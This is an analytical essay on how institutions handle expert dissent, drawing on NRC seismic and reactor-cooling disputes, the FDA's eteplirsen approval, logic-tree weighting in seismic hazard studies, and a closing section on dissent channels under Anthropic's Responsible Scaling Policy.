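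In 2015 PG&E delivered the calculation the NRC wanted, using a method in which experts combine competing models of the faults. The NRC accepted the models in 2016. In 2018, five years after Peck filed his DPO, PG&E estimated that earthquakes would damage a reactor core about 3 times in 100,000 years (3 × 10⁻⁵ a year). This estimate addressed the safety question more directly than either method in Peck's case because it accounted for how often strong earthquakes happen and what they would break.

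In March 2024 three groups, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Working Group, petitioned the NRC to close the plant immediately. The estimate they relied on was 47 times higher than PG&E's. It begins with the rate at which the two sides of the faults under the Irish Hills are moving past each other:

1. The petitioners' expert, Dr Bird, put the total movement on thrust faults, where one block of rock is pushed up over another, at 2.0 to 2.8 millimetres a year.
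2. He compared the area with Japan's Noto Peninsula, where a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in January 2024 moved the rock by an average of 2 metres.
3. Rock that moves 2.8 millimetres a year takes about 715 years to build up 2 metres of movement.
4. If every such earthquake damaged a reactor core, the rate would be 1 / 715, or 1.4 × 10⁻³ a year.

Over 20 years, the chance of core damage is almost 3% by the petitioners' figure and about 0.06% by PG&E's. Step 4 probably overstates the risk, because some of those earthquakes might leave the core intact. But even if only one in ten damaged it, the rate of core damage would still be almost five times PG&E's figure. The rate of movement in step 1 therefore matters most.

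The petitioners estimated that rate from the height difference in an old rock layer, from variations in gravity that suggested thickened crust, and from computer models based on GPS data. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (DD-25-01) rejected all three estimates on 26 June 2025. NRC staff noted that coastal terraces of known age show the hills rising by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres a year. They attributed the gravity readings to light sedimentary rock near the surface, as the scientists who published the data had done. The GPS models had low resolution near the plant, and the petitioners had assigned all the compression in the area to a single fault.

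Staff also doubted that the fault existed. It would need to be 70 to 100 kilometres long to produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and they thought it highly unlikely that repeated underground surveys had missed a fault that size. PG&E's model already included the possibility of thrust faulting, partly because Bird had presented his views at one of the company's workshops in 2012. The model also allowed for earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 on undiscovered faults.

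Bird replied that his estimate did not depend on one hidden fault, because the known thrust faults and some unmapped ones could share the movement. This weakens the NRC's point about the surveys, but also the comparison with Noto, since shorter faults that broke separately would produce smaller earthquakes. Bird had some support from PG&E's 2015 report, in which the company described compression of roughly 1 to 3 millimetres a year as "permissible" in the wider region. It was unclear how much of that compression occurs beneath the Irish Hills, and the terraces are better evidence of this than the low-resolution GPS models.

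The NRC's weakest argument was that few large earthquakes had occurred near the plant. Scientists have documented only two of about magnitude 5 there, in 1913 and 1916. But if a major earthquake happens every 715 years on average, there is about an 86% chance of seeing none in 110 years. The comparison with the Noto peninsula was also weak, because two plates are converging there at 14 to 16.5 millimetres a year, whereas the plates near Diablo Canyon mostly slide past each other.

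On the evidence in the ruling, the NRC's case against the 715-year figure was stronger than the petitioners' case for it. But the petition went to the same office that had approved PG&E's models in 2016. In May 2024 its reviewers proposed rejecting the petition on the grounds that it contained nothing significantly new. They accepted it for full review in August, after the petitioners sent more material and met with them in public. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists grants that Diablo Canyon's earthquake risk may be lower than that of some other US reactors, because PG&E designed it with extra resistance, but questions whether its standard is high enough.

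PG&E published an updated seismic assessment in February 2024, and a review panel appointed under the expert method approved it. The state's separate Independent Peer Review Panel took longer. Gordon Seitz of the California Geological Survey prepared its first response, *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*, and PG&E answered in January 2025. In February 2026 the state panel then asked PG&E for full supporting documents and a presentation that spring, and left other issues to PG&E's long-term studies (Independent Peer Review Panel, 2026). The panel advises the state's utilities regulator and cannot order a reactor to close.

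Meanwhile PG&E has kept the plant running past the end of its original licences, which expired in November 2024 and August 2025. Federal rules allow this while the NRC considers a renewal application filed in time. PG&E had applied in 2009 to renew the licences for 20 years, and in 2011 asked the NRC to delay the decision while it did more seismic work after Fukushima, according to PG&E's *Senate Bill 846 Independent Review Team Report*. It later withdrew the application and planned to close the plant, but California passed a law in 2022 to keep it open, and PG&E applied again in 2023.

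## Whether dissent can be judged without a written standard

Michael Peck and his managers mostly agreed about the earthquakes at Diablo Canyon, but they disagreed about which test the plant had to pass. A sceptic could conclude that reviewing a dissent is pointless unless both sides accept a written test beforehand. The argument runs:

1. A ruling on a dissent must be more than one expert's opinion against another's.
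2. Only a criterion that both sides share can make it more than that.
3. Without a shared criterion, the more senior person's opinion therefore wins, as it would have done with no review.

### Is a second opinion worth having?

The argument undervalues expert opinion. Suppose three reviewers examine a dispute with no written standard, and each of them, working alone, would reach the right answer 70% of the time. The chance that at least two of the three are right is

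p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p is the chance that one reviewer is right. With p at 70%, the majority is right about 78% of the time, although nobody has agreed on a criterion.

A majority vote works only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently and are right more often than not. Engineers who trained in the same office may share the same wrong assumption. If each of three reviewers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than relying on one reviewer. Nobody knows how often reviewers are right in a field where the right answer rarely comes to light.

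A panel's instructions can also reduce the benefit. When Eric Leeds, the head of the NRC's reactor office, appointed a panel in 2008, he asked for a consensus report that every member agreed to (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). An official reading such a report cannot tell whether three people agreed from the start or one of them gave way. The Palo Verde panel gave its decision-maker more information by reporting a split.

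Fairness, as well as accuracy, is a reason to want more than a bare judgment. An NRC engineer whose differing professional opinion (DPO) is rejected still has to carry out the decision, and deserves a reason they can check. Even if the decision is right, "I have considered your view and I disagree" doesn't give the engineer anything to check.

### Four kinds of standard

The claim that dissent can be judged only against a shared criterion depends on what counts as a criterion. Organisations use at least four kinds, and each lets a panel decide a different question.

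| Standard | What a panel can decide | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical limit | Whether a result is within the limit | Whether the limit is right |
| Required method | Whether people did what the rules require | Whether the outcome is safe |
| Broad legal test, such as "adequate protection" | Whether a judgement is reasonable and consistent with earlier ones | Exactly where the line falls |
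| Standard of procedure | Whether officials considered and answered the evidence | Who is right |

A numerical limit can settle many cases. After a pipe breaks in a reactor, fibres from torn insulation can reach the core and obstruct the cooling water. In 2012 the NRC let plant owners resolve this concern by showing, with approved methods, that less than 15 grams of fibre would reach each fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods). The agency closed the matter for 19 reactors on that basis between 2013 and 2016, according to NRC's *Issue 191*. A panel could check whether an owner had measured the fibre properly, but the limit would not help it judge an engineer's argument that 10 grams was already dangerous.

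A required method can settle a dissent just as decisively. After an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from the Columbia plant in Washington state, the owner had to review how far the underlying problem extended, and NRC inspectors accepted its review. An employee filed a DPO, and the panel upheld part of it. According to NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the inspectors' report mentioned other faults that had contributed to the shipment, including inadequate procedures for cleaning up the spent fuel pool. The panel could not understand why the inspectors had still found the owner's review appropriate, and it did not need to decide how dangerous the shipment was.

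Another panel sided with an employee who thought the NRC had been too strict. It found that the agency had no justification for penalising the Cooper plant in Nebraska in 2017 over issues that violated no requirement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*.

A panel has less to judge a dissent against when the legal test is broad. American law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but sets no numerical threshold for it. A panel can check whether the agency has treated similar plants alike, as the Palo Verde panel did when it compared that plant's request with DC Cook's. It can also conclude that no reasonable engineer would accept a particular risk. In less obvious cases, people can agree on the wording of the test and still disagree about whether a plant meets it.

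Reviewers can apply a procedural standard to any dispute, because they can tell whether an official read a report even if they cannot judge its contents. A fair hearing can still end in a wrong decision.

### A dissent against the yardstick

The 2008 panel was reviewing DPO-2008-001, which also came from an engineer who thought the NRC was asking too much. If a pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, emergency pumps send cooling water into the core. The water spills into the containment building and collects in a pit called a sump, and the pumps send it back to the core. The break also throws debris, such as insulation and paint, into the water. The NRC warned that the debris could clog the strainers in front of the pumps, or pass through the strainers and lodge in the core. Either could cut off cooling and damage the fuel.

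In 2004 the NRC told owners to analyse the problem and modify their plants if necessary, and almost all of them promised new strainers. Meanwhile, tests showed that chemicals in the water could form solids that made the blockage worse. The staff began asking owners to also account for these solids and for debris that got past the strainers.

Ralph Architzel, a senior reactor engineer who served on the team judging the owners' answers, filed the DPO in October 2008. According to *Decision on Differing Professional Opinion Appeal Concerning Closure Process* (Borchardt, 2009), he thought the new strainers had removed the most serious risk. He objected that the staff had written the criteria for compliance after the owners had changed their plants, and that the criteria piled one pessimistic assumption on another. He wanted reviewers to judge the remaining risk as a whole and close the issue,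 and argued that the NRC could return later to any plants still vulnerable.

The complaint about pessimistic assumptions is that, combined, they can describe a very unlikely event. Suppose reviewers assume that a pipe break tears off an unusually large amount of debris, that an unusually large share of it reaches the strainer, and that the chemical effects are unusually severe. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, all three happen in only 1 break in 8,000. But a violent break might both tear off more debris and carry more of it to the strainer, so the real chance could be much higher. Reviewers who do not know how the factors are related have a reason to be pessimistic about all of them.

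Architzel had proposed one of the panel's three members. Leeds told the panel to compare Architzel's approach with the existing one. In March 2009 the members agreed with Architzel that the existing process was inefficient, could spend time on matters of little importance to safety, and concentrated on compliance. They thought the concentration on compliance was right, because compliance with the regulations "presumptively assures" adequate safety. They expected a risk assessment to be extremely difficult, and thought it might even require owners to make more changes. Leeds accepted their conclusions in May and asked staff to look for ways to use more realistic scenarios.

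Architzel appealed in June. Among other things, he said he had never agreed to the panel's statement of his concerns. The statement said he considered the risk of strainer failure insignificant, when his point was that the modifications had addressed the worst of the risk. In November the executive director, Bill Borchardt, denied the appeal, seeing no compelling reason to change the agency's approach. Borchardt was "not pleased" with how long the issue had taken, but he did not think that cautious assumptions were unrealistic when the uncertainties were so large.

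The panel had answered a complaint about the compliance test partly by presuming that compliance was the right test. That presumption was agency policy, so the three colleagues on the panel could hardly have overturned it. But the written rule settled less than the panel implied. It required long-term cooling but did not say how much debris was too much, and Borchardt admitted that staff had adjusted the acceptance criteria as they learned more. The panel noted that the staff's assessments were qualitative and relied on engineering judgement. Both sides were therefore relying on judgement, and they disagreed about how cautious it should be and who should exercise it.

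The NRC later returned to some of Architzel's ideas. According to the NRC, one option for resolving the issue was to decide whether the remaining plants had reached "adequate protection" even though they had not demonstrated compliance. In 2012 the commissioners approved the fibre limit and also let owners use risk calculations, an approach the panel had considered difficult. The South Texas Project plant was the first to try these calculations. In July 2019 the NRC closed the issue on the grounds that owners had prevented blockage by installing larger strainers.

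That sounds like the argument Architzel made eleven years earlier, but it does not prove that he was right at the time. According to the NRC, its staff still had serious concerns in 2010 about plants with a lot of fibrous insulation that had not shown their strainers would work. Closing the issue in 2009 would have meant trusting those plants before anyone had evidence that their strainers would work.

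### Eteplirsen: agreement on the test, disagreement on the answer

In 2016 officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a written legal test for approving drugs, but they could not agree whether one drug met it. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They gradually lose the ability to walk and die in their teens, twenties or thirties. The drug, eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is meant to help the cells of about 13% of patients produce a shortened but partly working form of the protein. The FDA had not approved any drug for the disease.

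Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a change in a laboratory measurement, if that change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the application, opposed approval, while his superior Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug center, favoured it. In *Agency Scientific Dispute*, Unger (2016) divided the "reasonably likely" test into parts to show where he and Woodcock differed.

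| Question | Unger | Woodcock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is dystrophin a suitable thing to measure? | Yes | Yes |
| Did eteplirsen increase it? | Yes, but only one of the two studies was reliable | Yes |
| Was the increase large enough to make a benefit reasonably likely? | No | Yes |

The first study had 12 patients. Four took a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo for 24 weeks, after which all of them took the drug. After 180 weeks Sarepta measured dystrophin in 11 of them in two ways. Staining thin slices of muscle showed some dystrophin in 17.4% of fibres, compared with 1.1% in untreated samples. A Western blot, which measures the quantity of protein, found an average of 0.93% of the normal level. Staining counts a fibre with a trace of dystrophin the same as a fibre full of it, which may explain some of the gap.

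Most of the untreated samples came from other patients, and all of them came from a different muscle. Unger pointed out that this mattered because the amounts were so small. If the patients had started with 0.30% of normal dystrophin, about a third of the 0.93% would not have come from the drug.

The FDA therefore asked for results from a second study, in which Sarepta compared muscle from the same patients before treatment and after 48 weeks. Twelve patients had usable results. Their dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how Sarepta handled readings too low to measure accurately. Only one patient gained more than 1% of the normal level. The average increase was small but statistically significant, meaning that chance was unlikely to explain it.

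In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016) reports that Woodcock told a committee of outside advisers that nobody had set a threshold for dystrophin because no drug had raised it before. Woodcock also argued that reviewers try hard not to approve a useless drug but think less about rejecting one that works, a mistake that harms patients. The committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Unger thought approval would give patients false hope, discourage them from trying other treatments and lower the standard for later drugs. Much of this disagreement was about which mistake is worse, and neither study could have settled that.

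Woodcock also told the officials reviewing Unger's appeal that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because otherwise it could not afford to study eteplirsen and its other drugs. This is not evidence that a tiny amount of dystrophin helps anyone, though it may be a reasonable concern for a public official. Without a written standard, it would be harder to see that the argument was irrelevant to the decision.

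### The appeal, and what came after

The FDA had a panel procedure much like the NRC's, with one member chosen from the dissenter's list. But the panel would have advised Woodcock, the drug center's director. She and Unger agreed to skip the panel because it could have taken another 50 business days and probably would not have changed her mind. Unger appealed to the commissioner's office instead. Its review board, chaired by the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, could rule only on whether the center had considered the evidence and given Unger a chance to make his case.

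The board learned that Woodcock had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014. In May 2016, before reading the reviewers' draft reviews, she told them that she had reached a different conclusion. She signed her decision on 14 July and wrote that she had read Unger's memorandum, which he finished two days later. One reviewer had not commented on new arguments in her draft because he thought she had already decided.

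The board nevertheless found the process adequate. Unger had conceded that there had been enough time and opportunity for discussion, and Woodcock knew his arguments from many briefings. But the board noted that no formal process at any level would have reviewed the science behind his objection. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science thoroughly or ask a panel of experts to do it.

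Califf thought the central question in the dispute was whether the drug produced enough dystrophin to predict a benefit, according to BioCentury's *How much is enough?* (2016). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that he deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug on 19 September. Even Borio, whose board had found the procedure adequate, complained that Califf's draft decision played down how little dystrophin the drug produced, according to *Exondys Approval* in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

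The trial that was supposed to show who was right about eteplirsen did not happen on time. In December 2019 the FDA approved golodirsen, another Sarepta drug for Duchenne, based on the same unproven measurement. Unger had objected again, this time partly because of infections and possible kidney damage. Peter Stein, the official who sided with Sarepta, criticised the company for not running the eteplirsen trial promptly, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. More than three years after eteplirsen's approval, no one had shown whether it helped patients.

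The golodirsen approval supports Unger on one point, because he had expected the eteplirsen decision to set a precedent and Califf had not. It also shows an odd difference between appeals by companies and appeals by the FDA's own staff. Sarepta's appeal turned a rejection into an approval within four months, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta Scores Another Remarkable Approval With Vyondys 53 For Duchenne*. Unger's job was to judge the evidence, but his appeal led to a formal review only of whether his superiors had heard him out.

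### What review can do without a standard

Many institutions judge experts without numerical limits. Courts decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care, medical boards decide whether a doctor fell below accepted practice, and journal editors decide whether a paper is sound. But courts and medical boards do apply a broad standard, and their past cases gradually clarify what it means. A court that departs from an earlier ruling is expected to explain why.

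Dissent panels do not build up a comparable body of past cases, because the NRC handles few DPOs and keeps some of the files private. It did release Architzel's file in June 2010, according to NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010).

Journals come closest to working without a written standard. When reviewers disagree, as they often do, the editor decides, much as a manager would. But the author can send the paper to another journal and other scientists can repeat the experiment, while an engineer cannot take a reactor to a second regulator.

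Even so, a panel can be useful without an agreed criterion. It can find a calculation error, a missing test or a conclusion that contradicts the evidence presented with it, as the Columbia panel did. It can ask each side what result would change its mind, which often reveals that one side has no answer. Dividing a dispute into parts, as Unger did, helps even when it does not produce agreement, because the official who decides then knows which question they are deciding. Reviewers can also write their opinions separately before they meet, so that the most senior member does not determine what the others conclude.

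A procedure can also demand more than the FDA's did. Borio's board asked whether Unger had been able to speak and whether Woodcock had considered the evidence, and an official who has already decided can pass both tests. Passing would be harder if the official had to wait for the written reviews, give the reviewers time to check any new argument, and answer their strongest objection in writing. Under those rules, Woodcock might still have approved eteplirsen, but she would have had to explain how two or three parts in a thousand could help a patient, a link that Unger said she had never made.

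Procedure cannot determine how much is enough. On 3 June 2016 the FDA wrote to Sarepta that it expected to approve eteplirsen within four business days if the second study showed "a meaningful increase" in dystrophin, but it did not define "meaningful". Woodcock later admitted the results were disappointing but approved the drug anyway, and Unger had no figure to hold her to. Any figure would have been partly arbitrary, since no drug had raised dystrophin before, and too high a figure might have kept a useful drug from dying children. But if both officials had chosen a figure before seeing the results, neither could have adjusted it to fit them. An AI company that describes a dangerous capability only in words would have the same problem when a test result fell near the threshold.

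A standard is also needed to determine which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. Thiokol's managers lost sight of such a standard before the Challenger launch. It required a contractor to show that it was ready to fly, although it specified no temperature or probability.

Seniority decided both the debris dispute and the eteplirsen dispute, even though each had a written standard. The sceptic is therefore wrong to say that rank decides disputes because there is no standard, since someone still has to decide whether a standard has been met. A standard limits the reasons that person can give, but it can also protect a bad rule when the dissent is about the rule itself. That kind of dissent should go to people with the power to change the rule, not to a panel that has to apply it. In the debris case those people were the commissioners, and they did not allow risk calculations until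 three years after Architzel lost his appeal.

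## Recording expert disagreement as a range in seismic hazard studies

Scientists who estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants give each credible model a weight and include all the models in the calculation, so a view that most of the scientists doubt can still affect the earthquake that engineers design for. The FDA could not combine opposing views this way when Janet Woodcock and Ellis Unger disagreed about eteplirsen. It had to either approve the drug or not, so an official had to choose between them.

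### The calculation

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. The study team first identifies the faults and zones that could produce earthquakes. For each source it estimates ν, the number of earthquakes a year above some minimum size (magnitude 5, for example), and P, the fraction of them that would shake the site harder than the chosen level. P depends on how large the earthquakes are, how far away they happen and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. The yearly rate at the site is the sum over all the sources:

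rate = ν₁P₁ + ν₂P₂ + ν₃P₃ + …

If a fault produces one such earthquake every 50 years on average, and 1 in 200 of them would exceed the level, the fault contributes 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

Two earthquakes of the same size and at the same distance can shake a site differently, and P allows for that scatter. Scientists may also be wrong about the fault itself. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) separates these uncertainties with a thought experiment. Thousands of years of records from one site would remove nearly all doubt about the models, but nobody could use them to predict how hard the ground would shake next year. A logic tree records experts' disagreement about the models.

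### A logic tree with two branches

Each disputed question is a fork in the tree, each answer is a branch, and the weights on the branches at a fork add up to 1. Suppose most experts accept the fault model above. A few think the same data show that the fault can produce larger earthquakes, so that 1 in 20 would exceed the level, which gives a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The team gives the majority model a weight of 0.8 and the minority model 0.2. The mean rate is

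0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00028

or 2.8 in 10,000. The minority model supplies 2 of the 2.8, about 71%.

If a panel had picked the more likely model, the annual chance of exceeding the level would have been 1 in 10,000 and the other model would have had no effect. Over 40 years, the chance is about 1.1% with both models and 0.4% with the more likely model alone.

If the experts were also evenly split over how quickly shaking fades with distance, each branch would divide in two and the weights would multiply. The minority fault model would then appear on two branches, each with a weight of 0.1.

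| Weight on the minority model | Mean rate per 10,000 years | Share supplied by the minority model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 87% |

The minority view has this influence only if the decision uses the mean. The median, the value with half the weight on either side, is 1 in 10,000 in every row. Budnitz and colleagues left each study's sponsor to decide which figure mattered more. They warned that very unlikely high values can greatly affect an average, and said a decision-maker should see the whole range when the uncertainty is large.

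The mean also changes much less when the minority thinks the hazard is smaller. If the 0.2 branch gave 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the mean would fall only from 1 in 10,000 to 0.82 in 10,000. Putting the view of an engineer like Ralph Architzel, who thought the NRC's debris rules were too strict, on a branch would therefore change the mean little. This bias toward higher hazard estimates may be acceptable for a safety regulator.

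### Two studies that disagreed

In the 1980s two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at US nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, questioned experts individually and combined their answers to calculate the hazard at 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, organised geoscientists into teams to describe the earthquake sources, and its own analysts weighted the models of ground shaking.

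At most sites the mean results differed significantly, but the medians were much closer. A modest difference in weights can produce this pattern. In the table, raising the minority weight from 0.05 to 0.2 nearly doubles the mean and leaves the median unchanged.

The difference mattered for policy, and later comparisons never fully explained it. In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in its 1997 report that hazard studies disagreed mainly because of how the teams had gathered and combined expert views, and less because of the earth science. The committee based this judgement on wide experience, having decided not to search the two studies for errors. A National Academies review panel praised the report's contributions but noted that it dealt mainly with how to elicit and combine expert opinion,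 and much less with calculating the hazard.

The committee asked each study to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of the views that the informed scientific community would hold if it did the study itself. It did not expect experts to agree on one correct model. The person combining the views was to act as a kind of pollster. By 2018, when the NRC published *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, the aim had become to represent the range of "technically defensible interpretations". The newer wording should give a lone scientist with good evidence more weight than a poll would, but it also gives the study team more discretion over whose evidence is good.

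### Proponents, evaluators and reviewers

The procedure gives people separate roles, because an expert who has spent years on a model is poorly placed to judge it against competing models. A proponent argues for a model and answers challenges to it. A resource expert presents data without taking sides. Evaluators test the competing models, and integrators decide which ones go into the logic tree and with what weights. The same people normally serve as both evaluators and integrators.

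One person may change roles during a study, but must do so openly. An evaluator can argue for their own model in a workshop, but must then go back to judging it impartially. At its most elaborate level, the 1997 procedure also asked each expert for their own assessment and an estimate of how opinion was spread across the whole field. Experts could therefore report that colleagues disagreed without having to change their own assessments.

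Independent peer reviewers follow the study from the planning stage. They comment after each workshop and write a final letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical choices. A sponsor chooses one of four levels of effort.

| Level | How the team learns the range of views |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | It reviews the literature and draws on its own experience |
| 2 | It also contacts proponents and resource experts |
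| 3 | It brings them together to argue in workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams each make their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them |

A Level 3 study normally has three workshops, on the available data, the competing models and the team's draft. The reviewers question the team directly at the third workshop. The NRC treats Levels 3 and 4 as giving regulators equal confidence, and says cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3.

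Federal siting rules require an analysis of the uncertainty in a plant's safe shutdown earthquake, and the NRC gives probabilistic analysis as an example. After the Fukushima disaster, plant owners recalculated their seismic hazards in Level 3 studies. Teams have also used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. NRC staff took part in a Level 2 study, published in 2021, of how the ground beneath a site changes the shaking. The agency thinks the method would also suit tsunamis and volcanoes, but in 2018 it judged that there was too little experience with those hazards to write detailed instructions.

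### Objections to the weights

If a regulator required action above 2 in 10,000, the plant in the example would have to act whenever the minority model's weight exceeded about 0.11. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the outcome. The company that needs the licence pays for the study and appoints the project manager, who helps choose the team leaders and peer reviewers and issues everyone's contracts. Reviewers check whether the team has justified its weights, but do not judge the weights in detail. The industry also helped write the procedure. EPRI was a sponsor of the 1997 report, and one of its seven authors managed PG&E's geosciences department.

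The NRC tells sponsors not to intervene once a study has begun, and its own staff can attend the workshops as observers. The best safeguard is the requirement that the team document its work in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation. A critic who thinks the minority model deserves a weight of 0.4 can redo the calculation with that weight and get 4.6 in 10,000. The critic and the team can then argue about one visible number, whereas an engineer who loses a DPO can only argue with a manager's reasons.

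The team may also leave a model out. The NRC forbids the team from giving a model it considers indefensible a small weight just to include everyone. Exclusion has a large effect, since even a weight of 0.05 would have raised the mean in the example by 45%. But if the team had to include every claim, anyone could raise the figure by making an extreme one. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 would roughly double the mean even at a weight of 0.01. The team has to record its reasons for excluding a model, and the reviewers check them. Even so, a scientist whose model is excluded has no more influence on the result than an engineer whose DPO has failed.

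The sponsors of the 1997 report worried about the opposite problem, that one outlier could determine the result if every expert's view counted equally. They wanted the procedure to reduce the weight of a lone view that persisted after full discussion. But the outlier may be the expert who is right. Hearing a view does not settle the matter either, as the dispute over Bird's estimates for Diablo Canyon showed.

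### Shared mistakes, anchoring and cost

Weighting the available models cannot account for a hazard that nobody has thought of. The NRC acknowledges that experts tend to underestimate their own uncertainty and that the published models may not cover every reasonable possibility. Its remedies are to invite researchers who have proposed controversial models and to let the team build new ones. This gives the team more models to consider, but if all the experts have learned from the same few recorded earthquakes, they may still share a mistake.

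People also anchor, staying too close to the first number they see. That number might come from an earlier study of the site or from the strength of a reactor design the owner has already chosen. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only as ratios to a base case, so experts can see which disputes matter without learning how strong the calculated shaking is. It also advises teams not to write up their draft models in detail, because people are reluctant to change something they have worked hard to document.

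The agency says that simply telling experts about such biases is the most effective way to counter them, and that several projects have done this successfully. Those projects are weak evidence, because nobody on them knew how wide the range should have been.

Cost is the most practical objection. In 1997 the committee expected the most important studies to cost a million dollars or more, and a Level 3 or 4 study also needs a manager working at least half-time. No agency could do this for every dissent, least of all within the NRC's new deadlines for a DPO. The committee proposed spending the money on the issues that matter most. In its example of a bridge in Illinois, workshops might examine only the disputed evidence of large prehistoric earthquakes while one analyst handled the rest from the literature.

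The method also works only when the experts accept the same equation and disagree about its inputs. Michael Peck's argument about Diablo Canyon could not have been a branch on a logic tree, because it concerned the plant's licence rather than an input to the equation.

### Testing the ranges

The NRC says that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, so it relies on the procedure and the reviewers for assurance. The 1997 committee did set a test for the procedure. Separate groups using it should get results that overlap within their uncertainty, and a result should normally last five to ten years. The overlap requirement is easy to meet when the ranges are wide. The ten Level 3 studies that the NRC listed in 2018 as recent or under way do not test for overlap, because they covered different regions or different parts of the calculation.

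Later discoveries give some evidence of whether an old study's range was wide enough. PG&E's 1980s study of Diablo Canyon missed the Shoreline fault, but according to the company's own later calculation, the study's range had covered it.

Actual earthquakes are a better test in principle, but they provide evidence slowly. Suppose a plant runs for 30 years without the shaking in the example. The probability of this was 99.7% under the majority model and 97% under the minority model. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the minority model's weight should fall only from 20% to 19.6%.

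If the same two models had been in dispute at all 69 of Livermore's sites, and no site had felt such shaking in 30 years, the weight should fall to about 4%, assuming the sites were independent. But one earthquake can shake several plants, so the evidence would be weaker. Pooling the sites can also test only what they have in common, such as a model of how shaking fades with distance, so it can't resolve a dispute about a fault beside one plant. Predictions of weaker shaking, expected every few decades, are easier to check, but a study can get those right and still be wrong about the rare earthquake that could damage a reactor.

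## Dissent channels in frontier AI companies

An AI company deciding whether to release a model cannot combine its experts' views by weighting them, as a seismic hazard study does, so an executive chooses between them. Staff can usually report that the company broke one of its own safety rules, but contesting a judgement made within the rules is much harder.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had both a clear breach of its rules and a decision that rested on judgment. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, and admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. An employee could have identified that breach by checking the dates. In February 2026 it decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote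 that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An employee who disagreed would have had no broken rule to report.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote in February and revised again in July, a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the danger of its models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company's specialists draft the report.
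2. The company asks staff to criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with training or release.
4. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board.

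Under the policy, a dissenter's argument reaches the directors even if both executives reject it. No rule guaranteed this at NASA in 1986. But the directors receive the argument after the decision, and the policy does not require the executives to answer it. An NRC engineer who filed a differing professional opinion could at least expect a written ruling with reasons.

The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having technical authority, because the officer must approve decisions about developing and releasing models. But the officer works under a chief executive who must also run the business, and the policy has no rule for resolving a deadlock between them.

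The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic thinks the whole industry is creating a high risk and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to it, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

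The hardest judgement in the policy is whether AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. One test is whether progress is running, or will run, at twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, so a year at double pace would multiply it by 9², or 81. The pace relative to normal is

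ln(measured gain) / ln(normal gain)

Suppose the measured gain is 40-fold. If the normal gain is 9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as usual and the company is below the threshold. If the normal gain is 6, progress is about 2.1 times as fast and the company is over the threshold, provided automation is a plausible cause. Nobody can observe the normal gain once AI does much of the research, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July, it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

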